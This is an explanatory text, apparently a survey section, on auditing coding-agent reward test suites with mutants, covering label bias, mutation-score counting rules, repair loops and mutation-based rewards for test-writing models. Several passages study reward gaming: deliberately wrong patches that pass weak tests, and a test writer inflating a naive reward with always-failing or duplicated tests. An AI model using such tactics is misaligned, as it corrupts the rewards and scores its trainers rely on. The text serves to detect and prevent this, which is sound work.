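Wrong submissions from a contest website have a label-selection problem, because the website labels a submission wrong when its tests reject it. Those same tests will therefore have a true negative rate of 100% on these submissions, even if they accepted other wrong ones.

If a website had judged the seven parcel submissions with the two original tests, it would have labelled D, the program with the wrong boundary, as correct. Measured against those labels, the original suite accepts 4 of 4 "correct" programs and refuses 3 of 3 "wrong" ones. Adding the test fee(11) = 7 makes the suite refuse D, which lowers its true positive rate to 3 of 4 even though the suite has improved.

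*CodeHacker* and the comparison by He and colleagues avoid the simplest form of this problem because they take the labels from the websites' tests and measure a different suite. The true negative rate then shows how close the suite comes to the website's tests, but it does not reveal errors that both miss. The same limit applies to *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark whose tests reach 100% on both rates after experts added to the automatically generated ones, because the result covers only the solutions that its builders had collected. Repository tasks usually have no independent source of labels, so the label on an agent's patch often comes from the tests under examination.

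False labels on accepted programs distort the true positive rate. If 2% of the submissions labelled correct are really wrong, a perfect suite will have a measured rate of 98%. When Shi and colleagues added the new inputs, their true positive rate fell slightly, from 96.02% to 95.86%. They argue that it fell because the new tests exposed faults in programs that the websites had accepted.

This is plausible, because a program that gives a wrong answer is wrong whatever its label, as long as the input is valid, the expected output is right and the checker is fair. Human experts checked 600 of the new inputs and found them all valid. But this argument applies only to the drop of 0.16 points. About 4% of accepted programs had already failed the older tests, and those failures could come from false labels, bad tests or different time limits. A tester can investigate by running several accepted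 programs on the disputed input. If only one gives a different answer, its label is probably false. If they split evenly, the problem probably allows more than one answer.

The label "wrong" needs care too. The CodeContests paper reported in 2022 that about 42% of the accepted programs checked gave right answers but were too slow. A reward test suite should reject such programs only if the task states a time limit. Invalid tests can also reject a wrong program for a bad reason. When Shi and colleagues corrected the validators and dropped the invalid inputs, the true negative rate on problems with several right answers fell from 82.18% to 82.08%, because a few wrong programs had failed only on those inputs.

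### Mistakes that depend on who wrote the program

He and colleagues found that a suite's results depend on who wrote the wrong programs. Their tests were more precise than TACO's on every model's programs, but slightly less precise on programs by people. The human programs came from a different set of problems, which may account for some of this difference. Running out of time caused 14.9% of the failures among human programs and 30.0% among the three models' programs, so a tester who collected only human submissions would put too little weight on large inputs.

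Liu and colleagues left out one model at a time, which tests whether other models' mistakes are a good guide to a new model's. This doesn't solve the problem for a policy in training, because the policy's own mistakes change. Suppose that of 100 wrong parcel programs, 90 forget the surcharge and 10 have the wrong boundary. The two original tests reject the first kind and accept the second, so the true negative rate is 90%. Training then makes the forgotten surcharge ten times rarer, since it never earns a reward, and leaves the wrong boundary as common as before. That leaves 9 programs of the first kind and 10 of the second, so the rate falls to 9 out of 19, or 47%, even though the suite hasn't changed.

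In practice the second mistake would also become more common, because training rewards it, so a tester should collect new samples from the policy during training. Even a large early sample will contain few deliberate attempts to pass the tests without solving the task if the policy has not yet learned to make them.

### Natural mutants compared with artificial ones

Natural mutants are more realistic than those made by mutation operators, especially when the whole approach is wrong. A mutation operator applied to a fast program will rarely turn it into the slow tree program, or into one that compares texts by their hashes. Natural mutants also show how common each mistake is, but as a result the true negative rate depends heavily on a few frequent mistakes. If 90 of 100 wrong programs make the same mistake, a test suite that catches it has a true negative rate of at least 90%.

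Artificial mutants can be made for any task that has a reference solution, but natural ones exist only if people or models have already attempted the task. Even in CodeContests, one of the largest collections, 13% of the problems that Wang and colleagues kept had fewer than ten correct submissions or fewer than ten wrong ones. For a new task, a tester can have several models write solutions, but must then find out which are wrong. That requires a more reliable check than the suite under test, such as careful review or a much larger set of tests.

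Artificial mutants also let the tester choose which requirement to break, as in TestSuiteBench. Natural mutants exist only for requirements that somebody has broken. If every parcel program submitted handled light parcels correctly, only an artificial mutant such as m8, which charges the wrong fee below 10 kilograms, would reveal that a suite lacks a test for light parcels.

*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses both wrong human submissions and deliberately altered programs to check its judges. It provides local judges for 322 contest problems in which a program gets its input by querying the judge. For each problem, the team collected 15 accepted and 15 refused submissions, then made another 15 wrong programs by changing submissions slightly, for example so that they made too many queries. A judge had to match the official verdict on every human submission and refuse every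 altered program. If it failed, a model revised it up to three times, and human experts had to finish 31 of the judges.

Fifteen wrong submissions are still a small sample. At 95% confidence, a judge that rejects all of them could accept up to 18% of similar wrong programs, because 0.82¹⁵ is about 0.05.

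## Auditing the tests that grade coding agents

Before builders use a task to train or score a coding agent, they have to decide whether its reward test suite is good enough. In 2026 several of them decided this by running their suites on mutants of the reference solution. Their audits roughly follow these steps:

1. Run the hidden suite on the reference solution, and stop if it fails.
2. Generate mutants and discard those that do not build.
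3. Remove equivalent and specification-equivalent mutants.
4. Run the hidden suite on each remaining mutant and record the reason for each failure.
5. Compare the mutation score with a threshold. Accept the task if the score reaches it, and otherwise repair the suite or drop the task.

In the parcel task, the third step removes m1, which is equivalent, and m7, which only adds an error for a weight of 0. The original tests kill four of the other five mutants, m2 to m6, for a score of 80%. This is below the 95% threshold, so the task goes back for repair.

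### A 95% threshold for hardware designs

In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) audited tests for hardware design tasks, in which a model reads a description of a circuit and writes it in a language such as Verilog. A program called a testbench then feeds signals to a simulation of the circuit and checks its outputs. Bhadra built 60 such tasks with the help of AI coding assistants and required each testbench to kill at least 95% of the mutants of its reference circuit. The mutation operators include shifting the boundary of a comparison, inverting an output and deleting an assignment.

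To check the audit itself, Bhadra added a dummy task with an empty testbench that always passes. That testbench can't kill any mutants, so its score should have been 0%, and it was.

A fixed threshold is stricter for some tasks than for others. The 60 tasks have between 3 and 263 usable mutants each, with a median of 11. In a task with fewer than 20 mutants, one survivor is enough to fail. In the largest task, the testbench could miss 13 mutants and still pass. The threshold also doesn't depend on which mutants survive. If a tool made 30 mutants of the fee function and only m4 survived, the suite would pass with 97% and still reward code with the wrong boundary. A tester should read the surviving mutants even when the score is above the threshold.

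Bhadra then ran the same mutation operators on RTLLM v2.0, a public benchmark of 50 circuits. The reference circuit passed its testbench in 46 cases. In one of the other four, a divider, the reference gave a wrong result for 123 ÷ 123. The remaining three had problems that may come from the simulator, so Bhadra left them out instead of scoring them as 0%.

Of the 46 testbenches, 33 (72%) fell below the threshold. The median score was 74.0%, but the testbenches killed only 56.8% of all 775 mutants, because the circuits with the most mutants tended to have the weakest tests. The median score was 100% for the third of the circuits with the fewest mutants and 61.4% for the third with the most.

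Three testbenches scored 0%. One tests an adder whose only mutant inverts the sum, so the testbench accepts an adder that gets every sum wrong. Another tests a circuit whose ten mutants all come from the same operator, so its score shows only that the testbench misses that kind of fault.

Outsiders can't audit a benchmark that keeps its reference solutions private. Bhadra looked at 302 tasks from CVDP, NVIDIA's hardware benchmark, and found no usable reference solution in the public release. NVIDIA withholds the solutions to keep them out of training data. The owners of such a benchmark could still run the audit and publish the scores.

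### What counts as a kill

Bhadra first reported that all 60 testbenches passed the threshold. Two corrections reduced the number to 46.

| Counting rule | Testbenches that reach 95% |
|---|---|
| Leave out mutants judged equivalent by hand, and count every rejection as a kill | 60 of 60 |
| Put those mutants back | 49 of 60 |
| Count only failures in the testbench's simulation | 46 of 60 |

The original count left out 72 mutants in 12 tasks because Bhadra had reasoned that they were equivalent. When Bhadra ran them, the testbenches killed 36, so at least half of these judgments were wrong. Running excluded mutants is an easy way to catch wrong exclusions, but it can't confirm that the other 36 are equivalent, since the tests may have missed them.

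The original count also included rejections that had nothing to do with the testbench. Of 1,245 mutants, 96 did not compile. A separate tool that checks formal properties of a circuit caught a few others that the testbench had missed. Bhadra then counted only the testbenches' kills among the 1,149 mutants that compiled, which gave 1,105 (96.2%).

Compile failures affect the score more when a language model writes the mutants. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, about a third of the models' mutants did not compile. At that rate, a suite that kills 70% of the mutants that compile would score 80% if the compile failures also counted as kills, even though no test ran on them.

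Crashes in Python inflate the score in a similar way, because a test can kill a crashing mutant without checking any result. A policy's program should earn no reward if it crashes, but killing a crashing mutant is little evidence of how well the tests check results. An auditor can record whether each test failed on a wrong result or on an error, and count only wrong results as kills, except in tasks that are about avoiding an error.

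Missing test files can produce a perfect mutation score. In one of Bhadra's tasks, the folder with the hidden tests was absent, so every mutant failed with the same setup error and the program reported that the tests had killed all 11 mutants. Running the reference solution first exposes the problem, because the reference fails with the same error. Bhadra's corrected program runs this check and makes no mutants if the reference fails.

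Timeouts are harder to classify. Bhadra found that a slow mutant could time out, and so count as killed, when many mutants ran at once, but survive when it ran alone. The audit now runs one mutant at a time and retries each timeout once with a longer limit. If the mutant times out again, the audit counts it against the testbench. Under this rule, the testbench for one RTLLM multiplier scored 82% even though no mutants survived. If the reward also rejects programs that time out, counting timeouts as kills matches the reward better, as long as the machines are equally busy during the audit and in training.

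### Changing the requirements before the code

In *LoLBench*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) made mutants by first editing the task statement. The benchmark's 100 tasks come from 29 large software systems, including the web framework Django. Each task statement is a proposal that the project's community wrote before adding a feature, and the statements average about 5,000 words. As in SWE-Gym, the hidden suite combines tests of the new feature with regression tests.

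For each mutant, the researchers altered one section of the proposal, and a language model then changed the reference solution to match. In the parcel task, this would mean changing "up to 10 kilograms" to "up to 11 kilograms" and rewriting the program accordingly, which gives m4. The researchers used three kinds of alteration:

| Alteration to the proposal | Mutants kept |
|---|---|
| Change a required value, condition or boundary | 1,205 (71%) |
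| Change the required structure or flow, for example by calling the old code | 325 (19%) |
| Remove a capability | 158 (9%) |

This method helps with specification-equivalent mutants because each mutant is designed to break a specific requirement. The model also had to name that requirement and describe a concrete situation in which the mutant and the reference solution behave differently. Language models and human experts then reviewed the candidates and kept 1,688.

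The original feature tests killed 1,031 of these mutants (61.1%). Peng and colleagues then had coding agents write 754 more tests, 622 of them to kill mutants that had survived. The original and added tests together killed 1,620 (96.0%).

The score of 61.1% covers only faults that the regression tests miss, because the researchers discarded every mutant that failed a regression test. It is also unclear how closely the mutants resemble the agents' mistakes. The agents' most common serious failure was not finding all the code that needed to change, and the best agent fully implemented only 26.3% of the proposals' sections. Mutants that remove a capability are probably the closest match, but they make up only 9% of the set.

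### Faults that appear only when the whole program runs

Some wrong programs pass every test that examines one part at a time. La, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *GameEngineBench*, studied this with 110 C++ tasks from nine games and plugins built on Unreal Engine 5, a widely used game engine. Their suites have tests at three main levels:

- Unit tests call single functions or objects.
- Integration tests place objects in an artificial game world.
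- Full-session tests run the actual game. In 71 tasks, additional copies of the game, called clients, connect to a server as they would for several players.

Language models helped draft the mutants, each with one fault, and the researchers used only those that passed a review for equivalence and validity. This left 567 mutants in 72 tasks, of which the test suites killed 550 (97.0%).

| Type of fault | Mutants | Killed by the full suite | Killed only by full-session tests |
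|---|---|---|---|
| Error inside one function | 207 | 97.1% | 45 |
| Inconsistency between files or classes | 91 | 96.7% | 35 |
| Work done at the wrong time | 76 | 94.7% | 28 |
| Error in sharing data between server and clients | 67 | 97.0% | 55 |
| Behaviour removed, declarations kept | 110 | 98.2% | 28 |
| Other | 16 | 100% | 3 |
| All | 567 | 97.0% | 194 |

Without the full-session tests, the suites would have killed only 356 mutants, or 63%. The difference is greatest for data shared between the server and its clients. A player's health, for example, can be correct on the server but never reach the other players' screens, and a test that runs only one copy of the game can't detect this.

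La and colleagues also explain why each of the 17 mutants survived. In 13 cases, a test ran the changed code, but its checks or inputs were not enough to distinguish the mutant from the reference solution. In one of these, a timer that should keep adding computer-controlled players fires only once. The test checks that the timer is active when the match starts but does not wait long enough for it to fire again. In three other cases, no test ran the changed code, and in the last, the tests could not reliably create the situation that reveals the fault.

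Mutants may not resemble the mistakes that agents make, so the researchers also looked at real submissions. They ran 11 combinations of model and agent software on all 110 tasks, which produced 1,210 submissions. Of these, 493 passed every test below the full-session level, but 209 of the 493 (42%) failed at least one full-session test. A suite without those tests would have rewarded all 209. Part of the reason is that some suites have no integration tests. In tasks that do have them, 69 of 269 submissions (26%) failed only at the full-session level.

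These failures appear to be real mistakes rather than false rejections. Two game developers checked 195 of the graded submissions against the task statements and agreed with every verdict.

The results for mutants and submissions were roughly similar, although the full-session tests looked somewhat more important with mutants. Those tests were the only ones to catch 35% of the killed mutants, compared with about 25% of the 821 submissions that ran and failed at least one test. A likely reason is that each mutant has a single fault, while a submission can have several, any of which may cause it to fail a simpler test.

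### Mutants held back from the repair

La and colleagues call their score of 97.0% an upper bound for new bugs, because they had used the same mutants to find and fix weak tests. The parcel task shows why this matters. After the tester adds fee(11) = 7 to kill m4, the suite kills all five mutants and scores 100%. Now take a new mutant that charges the flat fee only up to 5 kilograms:

fee(w) = 5 if w ≤ 5, and 5 + 2(w − 10) otherwise.

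It gives the correct fee at 3, 11 and 20 kilograms, so it passes all three tests, but it charges −1 for a 7-kilogram parcel. The perfect score showed that the repair had worked on the known mutants, but gave little indication of whether the tests would catch a different fault.

The same caution applies to the two scores in LoLBench. The 61.1% measures the original tests, which their authors wrote without seeing the mutants. The 96.0% mostly shows how many surviving mutants the coding agents killed with new tests.

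Bhadra measured how much revising testbenches can raise their mutation scores. Ten of the 60 testbenches had been revised because they scored poorly. Their median score before revision was 77.5%, close to RTLLM's 74.0%, so the comparison between the two benchmarks is partly between tuned and untuned tests. Only three of the ten reach the threshold under the corrected counting rules, because the revisions had partly involved leaving out inconvenient mutants.

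A suite can also fit its mutants without any repair. *TEA-Bench-BR* (Estevam, 2026) contains 144 tasks modelled on Brazil's screening process for autism in young children, in which an agent writes code to score fictitious questionnaires and decide on referrals. The hidden test cases killed all 1,955 non-equivalent mutants, which contain typical errors such as a wrong comparison at a cut-off score. Estevam points out that the mutation operators and the hidden cases target the same boundaries, so the result shows only that the tests cover the kinds of error the operators introduce.

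Each task in that benchmark comes from a template with randomly chosen cut-offs and age limits, so Estevam regenerated the whole set with new values. The new hidden cases killed 1,968 of 1,969 mutants. The surviving mutant treats every month as 30 days long when it calculates one follow-up date. This result is a good reason to repeat the audit whenever the tasks change. But the new mutants came from the same list of errors, so the second audit can't show how well the tests would catch errors not on the list.

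Some graders use mutants to decide how many tests to run. *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (Challen and Nordick, 2025) describes Questioner, which grades students' programs by giving random inputs to the reference solution and the student's program and comparing the results. To choose the number of inputs, Questioner runs the same random sequence of inputs on mutants of the reference solution until it has caught them all. For a function that checks whether three numbers are strictly increasing, Questioner needed 21 inputs to catch nine mutants.

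The number of random inputs needed depends on the mutant that is hardest to kill. If a random input kills a mutant with probability p, then n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With parcel weights drawn evenly from 1 to 100 kilograms, p is 1/100 for m4, so a 95% chance of killing it takes about 300 inputs.

Questioner stops once its tests have caught every mutant, so its score on those mutants is always 100%, and the tests have little margin for catching rarer faults. Challen and Nordick give the example of a program that adds one to every number except 960950. They regard such programs as a minor concern because a student who can write one has understood the exercise, but a model in training gets the full reward for the same program.

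To measure a repaired suite, a tester needs mutants that played no part in the repair. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) does this for tests of GPU kernels (programs that run on graphics processors). It generates mutants with 124 rules and splits them into a development set and a test set. Suites chosen on the development set also caught mutants in the test set. The score counts only mutants that at least one known suite kills. This avoids having to prove which mutants are equivalent to the original program, but it can overstate a suite's strength because it also leaves out faulty mutants that every known suite misses.

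A random split may hold back mutants that are too similar to the ones used for repair. Suppose the tester repairs the parcel suite with m3 and holds back m5. A test with a 20-kilogram parcel kills both, so m5 adds no information. Holding back all the mutants for one requirement is safer, as is making the held-back set with a different generator.

The held-back set also has to be large. A suite that kills all 60 held-back mutants could still miss up to about 5% of similar ones, since a suite with that miss rate would kill all 60 about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). Few tasks have 60 mutants to spare, so the tester usually has to combine held-back mutants from many tasks. The result then measures how well the repairs worked across those tasks, but not whether any single suite is adequate. Once the tester uses a held-back survivor to write another test, that mutant becomes part of the repair,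 so the next measurement needs new mutants.

Revised tests can also be checked against new submissions. La and colleagues revised their tests after looking at the agents' early attempts, then froze the suites and had every agent solve all the tasks again. The 209 submissions that failed only full-session tests come from this second round, so they had no influence on the tests that rejected them. Li and colleagues revised their contest judges until these matched the known verdicts. They later sent up to five new model-written solutions per task to the official judges, where the contest sites allowed it, and compared the verdicts.

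## Turning surviving mutants into new tests

A tester can repair a suite by writing tests for the mutants that survived the audit. The work is a loop:

1. Pick a mutant that passes the whole suite.
2. Decide whether it violates the task, and drop it if it doesn't.
3. Write a test that should fail on the mutant.
4. Run the test on the reference solution and discard it if it fails there. This is the reference check.
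5. Add the test to the suite, run it on the other survivors, and go back to the first step.

Suppose three mutants survive the original parcel tests. Mutant m4 charges the flat fee at 11 kilograms, m7 raises an error for a weight of 0, and the third charges the flat fee only up to 5 kilograms. The tester drops m7 because the task allows that error. For m4, the tester writes the test fee(11) = 7, which the reference solution passes and m4 fails. The third mutant also returns 7 at 11 kilograms, so it survives this test. It charges −1 for a 7-kilogram parcel, so in a second round the tester adds fee(7) = 5, which kills it.

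Language models can now write both the mutants and the tests, as in the system presented in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Harman, Ritchey and colleagues, 2025). According to *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Meta's engineers specify the kinds of fault that the tests should guard against, and the aim is to protect production code from later changes that break it. The same paper describes MutGen, which takes mutants of single functions from the Java tool PIT, prompts a model to write tests that kill the survivors, and repeats this with feedback on coverage.

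MutGen is designed to raise the mutation score, which suits programmers who test their own code. A reward test suite also has to accept correct programs that differ from the reference solution, so the second step of the loop matters more for rewards than in ordinary testing.

### What survivors add to plain prompting

A model can write extra tests without seeing any mutants, so finding survivors is worthwhile only if they lead to tests the model would otherwise have missed. Yu and colleagues measured this in March 2026 with SWE-ABS, their method for strengthening the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from Python projects.

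GPT-5 first wrote extra tests for unusual cases from a plain prompt containing the issue, the gold patch and the developers' tests. Two later stages improved on this.

The coverage stage targets relevant code that no test runs. A program marks the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. A coverage tool lists the marked lines that the tests miss, and the model writes tests to reach them.

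In the mutation stage, the model writes up to two mutants per task that pass the developers' tests but should be wrong. The three-way vote described earlier removes irrelevant mutants and labels the rest as equivalent or non-equivalent. If a non-equivalent mutant passes the tests from the coverage stage, the model gets two copies of the repository, one with the gold patch and one with the mutant. It has up to three attempts per mutant to edit the tests so that the gold patch passes and the mutant fails.

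The researchers measured the effect on patches from the 30 leading agents on the benchmark's public leaderboard as of 31 December 2025. Of these patches, 11,041 had passed the original tests. The table counts the tasks where the new tests reject at least one of them.

| Tests added | Tasks with a newly rejected patch | Average fall in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 190 | 10.34 points |
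| With the coverage stage | 198 | 11.30 points |
| With the coverage and mutation stages | 251 | 14.56 points |

Plain prompting accounts for about three quarters of the final count. The coverage stage added 8 tasks and the mutation stage added 53, although the paper's text gives the mutation figure as 44, which does not match its table. On those 53 tasks, the earlier tests were apparently not strict enough to catch the faults, even after the coverage stage had targeted the relevant lines.

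Altogether the new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. Each task cost about $2.50 and took 18.5 minutes. UTBoost, an earlier method without mutants, strengthened only 10 of the 500 tasks. Mutants explain little of the improvement over UTBoost, since plain prompting with GPT-5 had already strengthened 190 tasks.

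The results do not seem to depend on one model or benchmark. On a random sample of 50 tasks, SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for 31 with GPT-5 and for 31 with the open model GLM-4.7. It also strengthened the tests for 97 of 150 tasks from the harder benchmark SWE-bench Pro, so difficult tasks can have weak tests too.

### Mistakes that the new tests caught

Two of the researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches and sorted them by type of error.

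| Error | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 47 |
| Incomplete fix | 35 |
| Wrong type of value | 7 |
| Unhandled edge case | 6 |
| Off by one | 1 |
| Other | 4 |

One patch had the wrong logic for a "Save as new" button in Django's administration pages. The button creates a new record, so the issue required the page to show it to anyone who could add records. The agent's patch showed it only to users who could both add and change records. The developers' tests didn't include a user who could add records but not change them.

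The wrong boundary in the parcel task belongs to the smaller categories. Most of the agents' mistakes were larger, which may explain why the rules of ordinary mutation tools found few gaps in this benchmark. Li and colleagues built a similar system, PROBE, which mutates the function that the gold patch changes. They used 32 mutation operators and prompted GPT-5-mini for ten mutants per task. At least one operator mutant survived on 50 of the 500 tasks, and at least one GPT-5-mini mutant survived on 380. The comparison favours the model, because the researchers gave it the tests and asked for mutants that would pass them.

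At least one mutant of either kind survived on 385 tasks (77%). The researchers sampled 77 of these tasks to find out why the tests had missed the mutants. In 43 the tests tried too few inputs, and in 15 they skipped one of the paths that the patch changes. In another 13 the checks were too weak. For instance, Django's Paginator splits a list into pages, and one fix makes a loop over it return Page objects. The test converted each result to a plain list before comparing it, so it also accepted code that returned plain lists. In the other 6, the tests ignored conditions outside the program, such as a password already stored in an environment variable.

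A test written for one mutant can also catch a different mistake. In another Django issue, the gold patch changes the output format of escape() and updates urlize(), which reverses that format to recover web addresses. The developers' test checks only escape(), so a mutant with an altered urlize() survived. The new test sends text through both functions and checks the resulting address. It kills the mutant and also rejects a patch by the agent Trae that changed escape() but not urlize().

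PROBE added 1,014 tests to 211 tasks. The new tests lowered the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 points, and two repeat runs gave similar averages. Seven agents had the same original score in the PROBE and SWE-ABS studies. Their scores fell by an average of 7.3 points with PROBE and 14.8 with SWE-ABS. SWE-ABS used a stronger model and also kept tests that no mutant had prompted, so it may have caught more wrong patches. It may also have rejected more correct ones, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explains the larger drop.

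### Hiding the mutant from the test writer

In both systems, the model that writes the test can read the mutant's code, so it could write a test that detects that edit and little else. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, tried to prevent this by hiding the mutants' code from the test writer.

Their system, SessionFarmer, builds tasks from recorded sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. In 57.9% of the finished tasks, the developers' own change had touched no test files, so the system writes a complete suite for every task. One agent writes the task statement as a list of requirements, then up to five mutants that each break one requirement. A second agent writes the tests. The system accepts a suite only if it meets three conditions:

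- The reference solution passes in three separate runs, which helps to exclude tests with unstable results.
- At least one test of the requested change fails on the code as it was before the change.
- Each mutant fails a test for the requirement that it breaks. A failure in an unrelated test does not count.

When a mutant survives, the test writer learns which requirement it breaks, under what condition, and what goes wrong. In one task, a server's list of allowed visitors could contain single network addresses and address ranges, and an empty list admitted everyone. A mutant treated the list as empty if either kind was missing, so a list with only ranges let in every visitor. The first suite tested only lists with both kinds. After the feedback, the writer added a test with a single range and a visitor from outside it, which killed the mutant.

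The first suites that ran properly missed 271 of 1,307 mutants (20.7%), and later versions had to catch them. This is a second sign that surviving mutants lead to tests a model does not write unprompted. Lu and colleagues did not compare writers who could see the mutants with writers who could not, so the benefit of hiding the code is unmeasured. The writer can also learn a good deal about which input to try from the description of the condition.

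### Tests that fail on the reference solution

A broken test fails on every program, including the mutant. The test fee(11) = 8 rejects m4, which returns 5, but it also rejects the reference solution. Models often write such tests. In Rajan's audit, Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) wrote tests for 11 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each test was supposed to reject a patch generated with another prompt to pass the existing tests without solving the issue.

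Of 111 new tests, 40 passed on the gold patch, 65 failed, and 6 crashed or never ran. The 65 failing tests, 61.9% of those with a clear result, would have rejected a correct program. Rajan re-examined six of them and found an ordinary bug in each, such as a wrong import path or a check that required the opposite of the documented behaviour. Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, but one short run on the gold patch catches all of them.

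Passing the reference check does not show that a test rejects the wrong patch. Rajan first left this decision to a model, which read each test and voted three times on whether it would block the patch. Over four versions of the procedure, the model claimed 92 times that a test would do so. Running the tests settled 61 of these claims:

| What happened when the test ran | Claims |
|---|---|
| Passed on the gold patch and failed on the wrong patch, as claimed | 31 |
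| Failed on the gold patch | 14 |
| Passed on both patches | 16 |

All 14 failures on the gold patch came from the version without a reference check. In the three versions with the check, 26 of the 42 settled claims were right, and the tests behind the other 16 blocked nothing. In the version without it, the model reported repairing 7 of the 8 tasks with real gaps but had repaired only 1.

A vote by models is still useful for deciding whether a surviving mutant violates the task, but the tester can find out whether a test fails on a given patch by running it.

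Test runs can mislead if the tester runs the wrong program. Rajan found two such errors in the audit's scripts, and neither had produced an error message. One script looked up its target patches by position in a file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 patches were not the intended ones. Another applied only the parts of a patch that fitted the code and ran the tests anyway. A script should stop if a patch does not apply in full, and should count a crashed or skipped test as a failed check.

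The loop worked much better with both runs in place. Rajan's later audit covered 324 wrong fixes in the training data of an open coding agent, and for 290 of them (90%), the procedure produced a test that the correct fix passes and the wrong one fails.

### Tests that reject other correct programs

A test can pass on the reference solution, kill the mutant and still be too strict. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this at several points, including with a prompt that tells the model to find and loosen tests that are too close to the gold patch. In an Astropy task, for example, a new test required an exact error message. The revised test checked only that the message contained words such as "expected" and the names of the relevant columns.

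Even so, 53 of the 500 finished suites still contained tests that were too strict. One of these suites was for pytest, a Python testing tool. Pytest crashed when it displayed a bytes parameter while Python was set to treat certain automatic conversions from bytes to text as errors. The gold patch displays the value with a safe function and limits it to 42 characters. The issue mentions no limit, and the function's default is 240. A new test required at most 42 characters, so it rejected patches that fixed the crash but kept the default.

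The researchers corrected these tests by hand, and the totals above include the corrections. Without the 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches instead of 2,184, so nearly a quarter of the rejections come from tasks where a person had to correct the tests. The analysis of 100 sampled patches has no category for patches that turned out to be correct, so it is weak evidence that the remaining rejections are right.

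PROBE filters out tests of this kind automatically. Li and colleagues rewrite the gold patch without changing its behaviour, such as by renaming variables or turning a for loop into a while loop, and discard any test that fails on a rewritten version. A model then reviews the remaining tests for details specific to the gold patch. These two checks cut the candidate tests from 1,316 to 1,014. Two of the researchers later examined 66 newly rejected patches and judged all of them incorrect, although they mention one ambiguous case.

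The rewritten versions expose only tests that depend on how the code is written. Every rewritten version of the parcel solution still returns 5 for a weight of 0, so the test fee(0) = 5 would pass on all of them. The pytest test with its limit of 42 characters would also pass on every rewritten version, so only the model's review could catch these two tests.

SessionFarmer instead checks the tests against a real attempt at the task. Once a suite kills all its mutants, a separate agent solves the task without seeing the tests. The test writer reads this solution, judges whether it meets the requirements, and compares that judgment with the test result. If they differ, the writer revises the tests, which must then match the judgment and still kill every mutant.

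To measure the effect, Lu and colleagues took 30 tasks where the refinement had changed the tests and ran the first and final suites on new attempts by two models. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled the attempts as correct or wrong. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

| Attempts by | Suite | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | First | 34 of 50 | 3 of 37 |
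| GPT-5.6 Terra | Final | 17 of 50 | 9 of 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | First | 38 of 47 | 5 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | Final | 23 of 47 | 12 of 40 |

The first suites rejected most of the correct programs. The final ones rejected far fewer but accepted more wrong programs, because the revisions had also relaxed useful checks. The final suites are still a better source of rewards, because across both models they accepted 57 correct programs instead of 25, while the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose only from 24% to 27%.

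The final suites killed all their mutants but still accepted 21 of 77 programs labeled as wrong. No person checked those labels, so some may be mistaken, but the gap is too large to ignore.

These results suggest that good test suites are hard to write automatically. Rajan cites *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which found that only 9.21% of model-written suites both accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones.

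### Three runs for every new test

A different program reveals each kind of bad test, so the tester should run every new test on the reference solution, the surviving mutant that prompted it, and other correct solutions. In the table, the other correct solution is a parcel program that returns 0 for a weight of 0.

| New test | Written to kill | Reference solution | Survivor | Other correct solution | Decision |
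|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fee(11) = 7 | m4 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Keep |
| fee(11) = 8 | m4 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Discard, wrong expected fee |
| fee(12) = 9 | m4 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Discard, kills nothing |
| fee(0) = 5 | m7 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Discard, too strict |

Only the third run catches the last test, which exists because someone mistook m7 for a faulty program.

The hardest part is obtaining other correct solutions. A tester can use attempts by several models or, as in SWE-ABS, mutants that the judges consider permitted. Someone has to judge these programs against the task statement instead of relying on labels from the old tests.

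Checking a new test against one alternative solution is not enough to catch a test that rejects correct programs. If a test rejects a share q of all correct programs, n independent correct programs all pass it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A test that rejects 20% of correct programs would pass a check with one alternative 80% of the time. With 14 alternatives, that falls to about 4%.

Small false-rejection rates also add up across tests. PROBE added about five tests per task. If each of five tests independently rejected 3% of correct programs, together they would reject about 14% (1 − 0.97⁵). A tester should therefore also run the finished suite on all the known correct solutions and add no more tests than the surviving mutants require.

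## Rewarding models for writing tests that kill mutants

SWE-ABS and SessionFarmer prompt existing models to write tests. Trainers can also use mutants to improve the test writer. The model writes tests for a program, and its reward rises with the number of the program's mutants that the tests kill. The trained model can write tests that grade the programs of a separate policy.

### What each part of the reward prevents

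If the reward were just the share of mutants that fail at least one test, the model could earn the maximum with a test asserting fee(3) = 0, which fails on every program. The reference check prevents this by giving no reward, or a penalty, for a test that fails on the reference solution.

If the trainer rewarded each test for every mutant it kills, the model could also inflate its reward by repeating tests. Writing fee(20) = 25 ten times would earn the reward for the same four mutants ten times. Trainers therefore count only mutants that no earlier test in the suite has killed. The model could still pad the suite with tests that kill no new mutants, so trainers also penalize those tests.

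Zhu and colleagues combine all three ideas in MIST-RL. The reward for the test in position t is:

- a fixed penalty, if the test fails on the reference solution;
- −0.5 · e^(t/10), if the test passes but kills no new mutant, so that padding costs more in a longer suite;
- 0.05 · Q + β · W, if the test kills new mutants. Q scores the form of the checks and favours exact comparisons over vague ones. W is the total weight of the new mutants, which is higher for mutants in complex code.

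The reward for the suite is the sum of these values divided by the square root of the number of tests.

The paper gives two sets of constants that encourage very different behaviour. With β = 3 and a penalty of 1 for a failing test, a test that would kill one mutant of weight 1 is worth trying if it has more than a 25% chance of being correct. With β = 1 and a penalty of 10, the chance must exceed about 91%. For a reward test suite the lower penalty seems better, since the reference check removes failing tests anyway.

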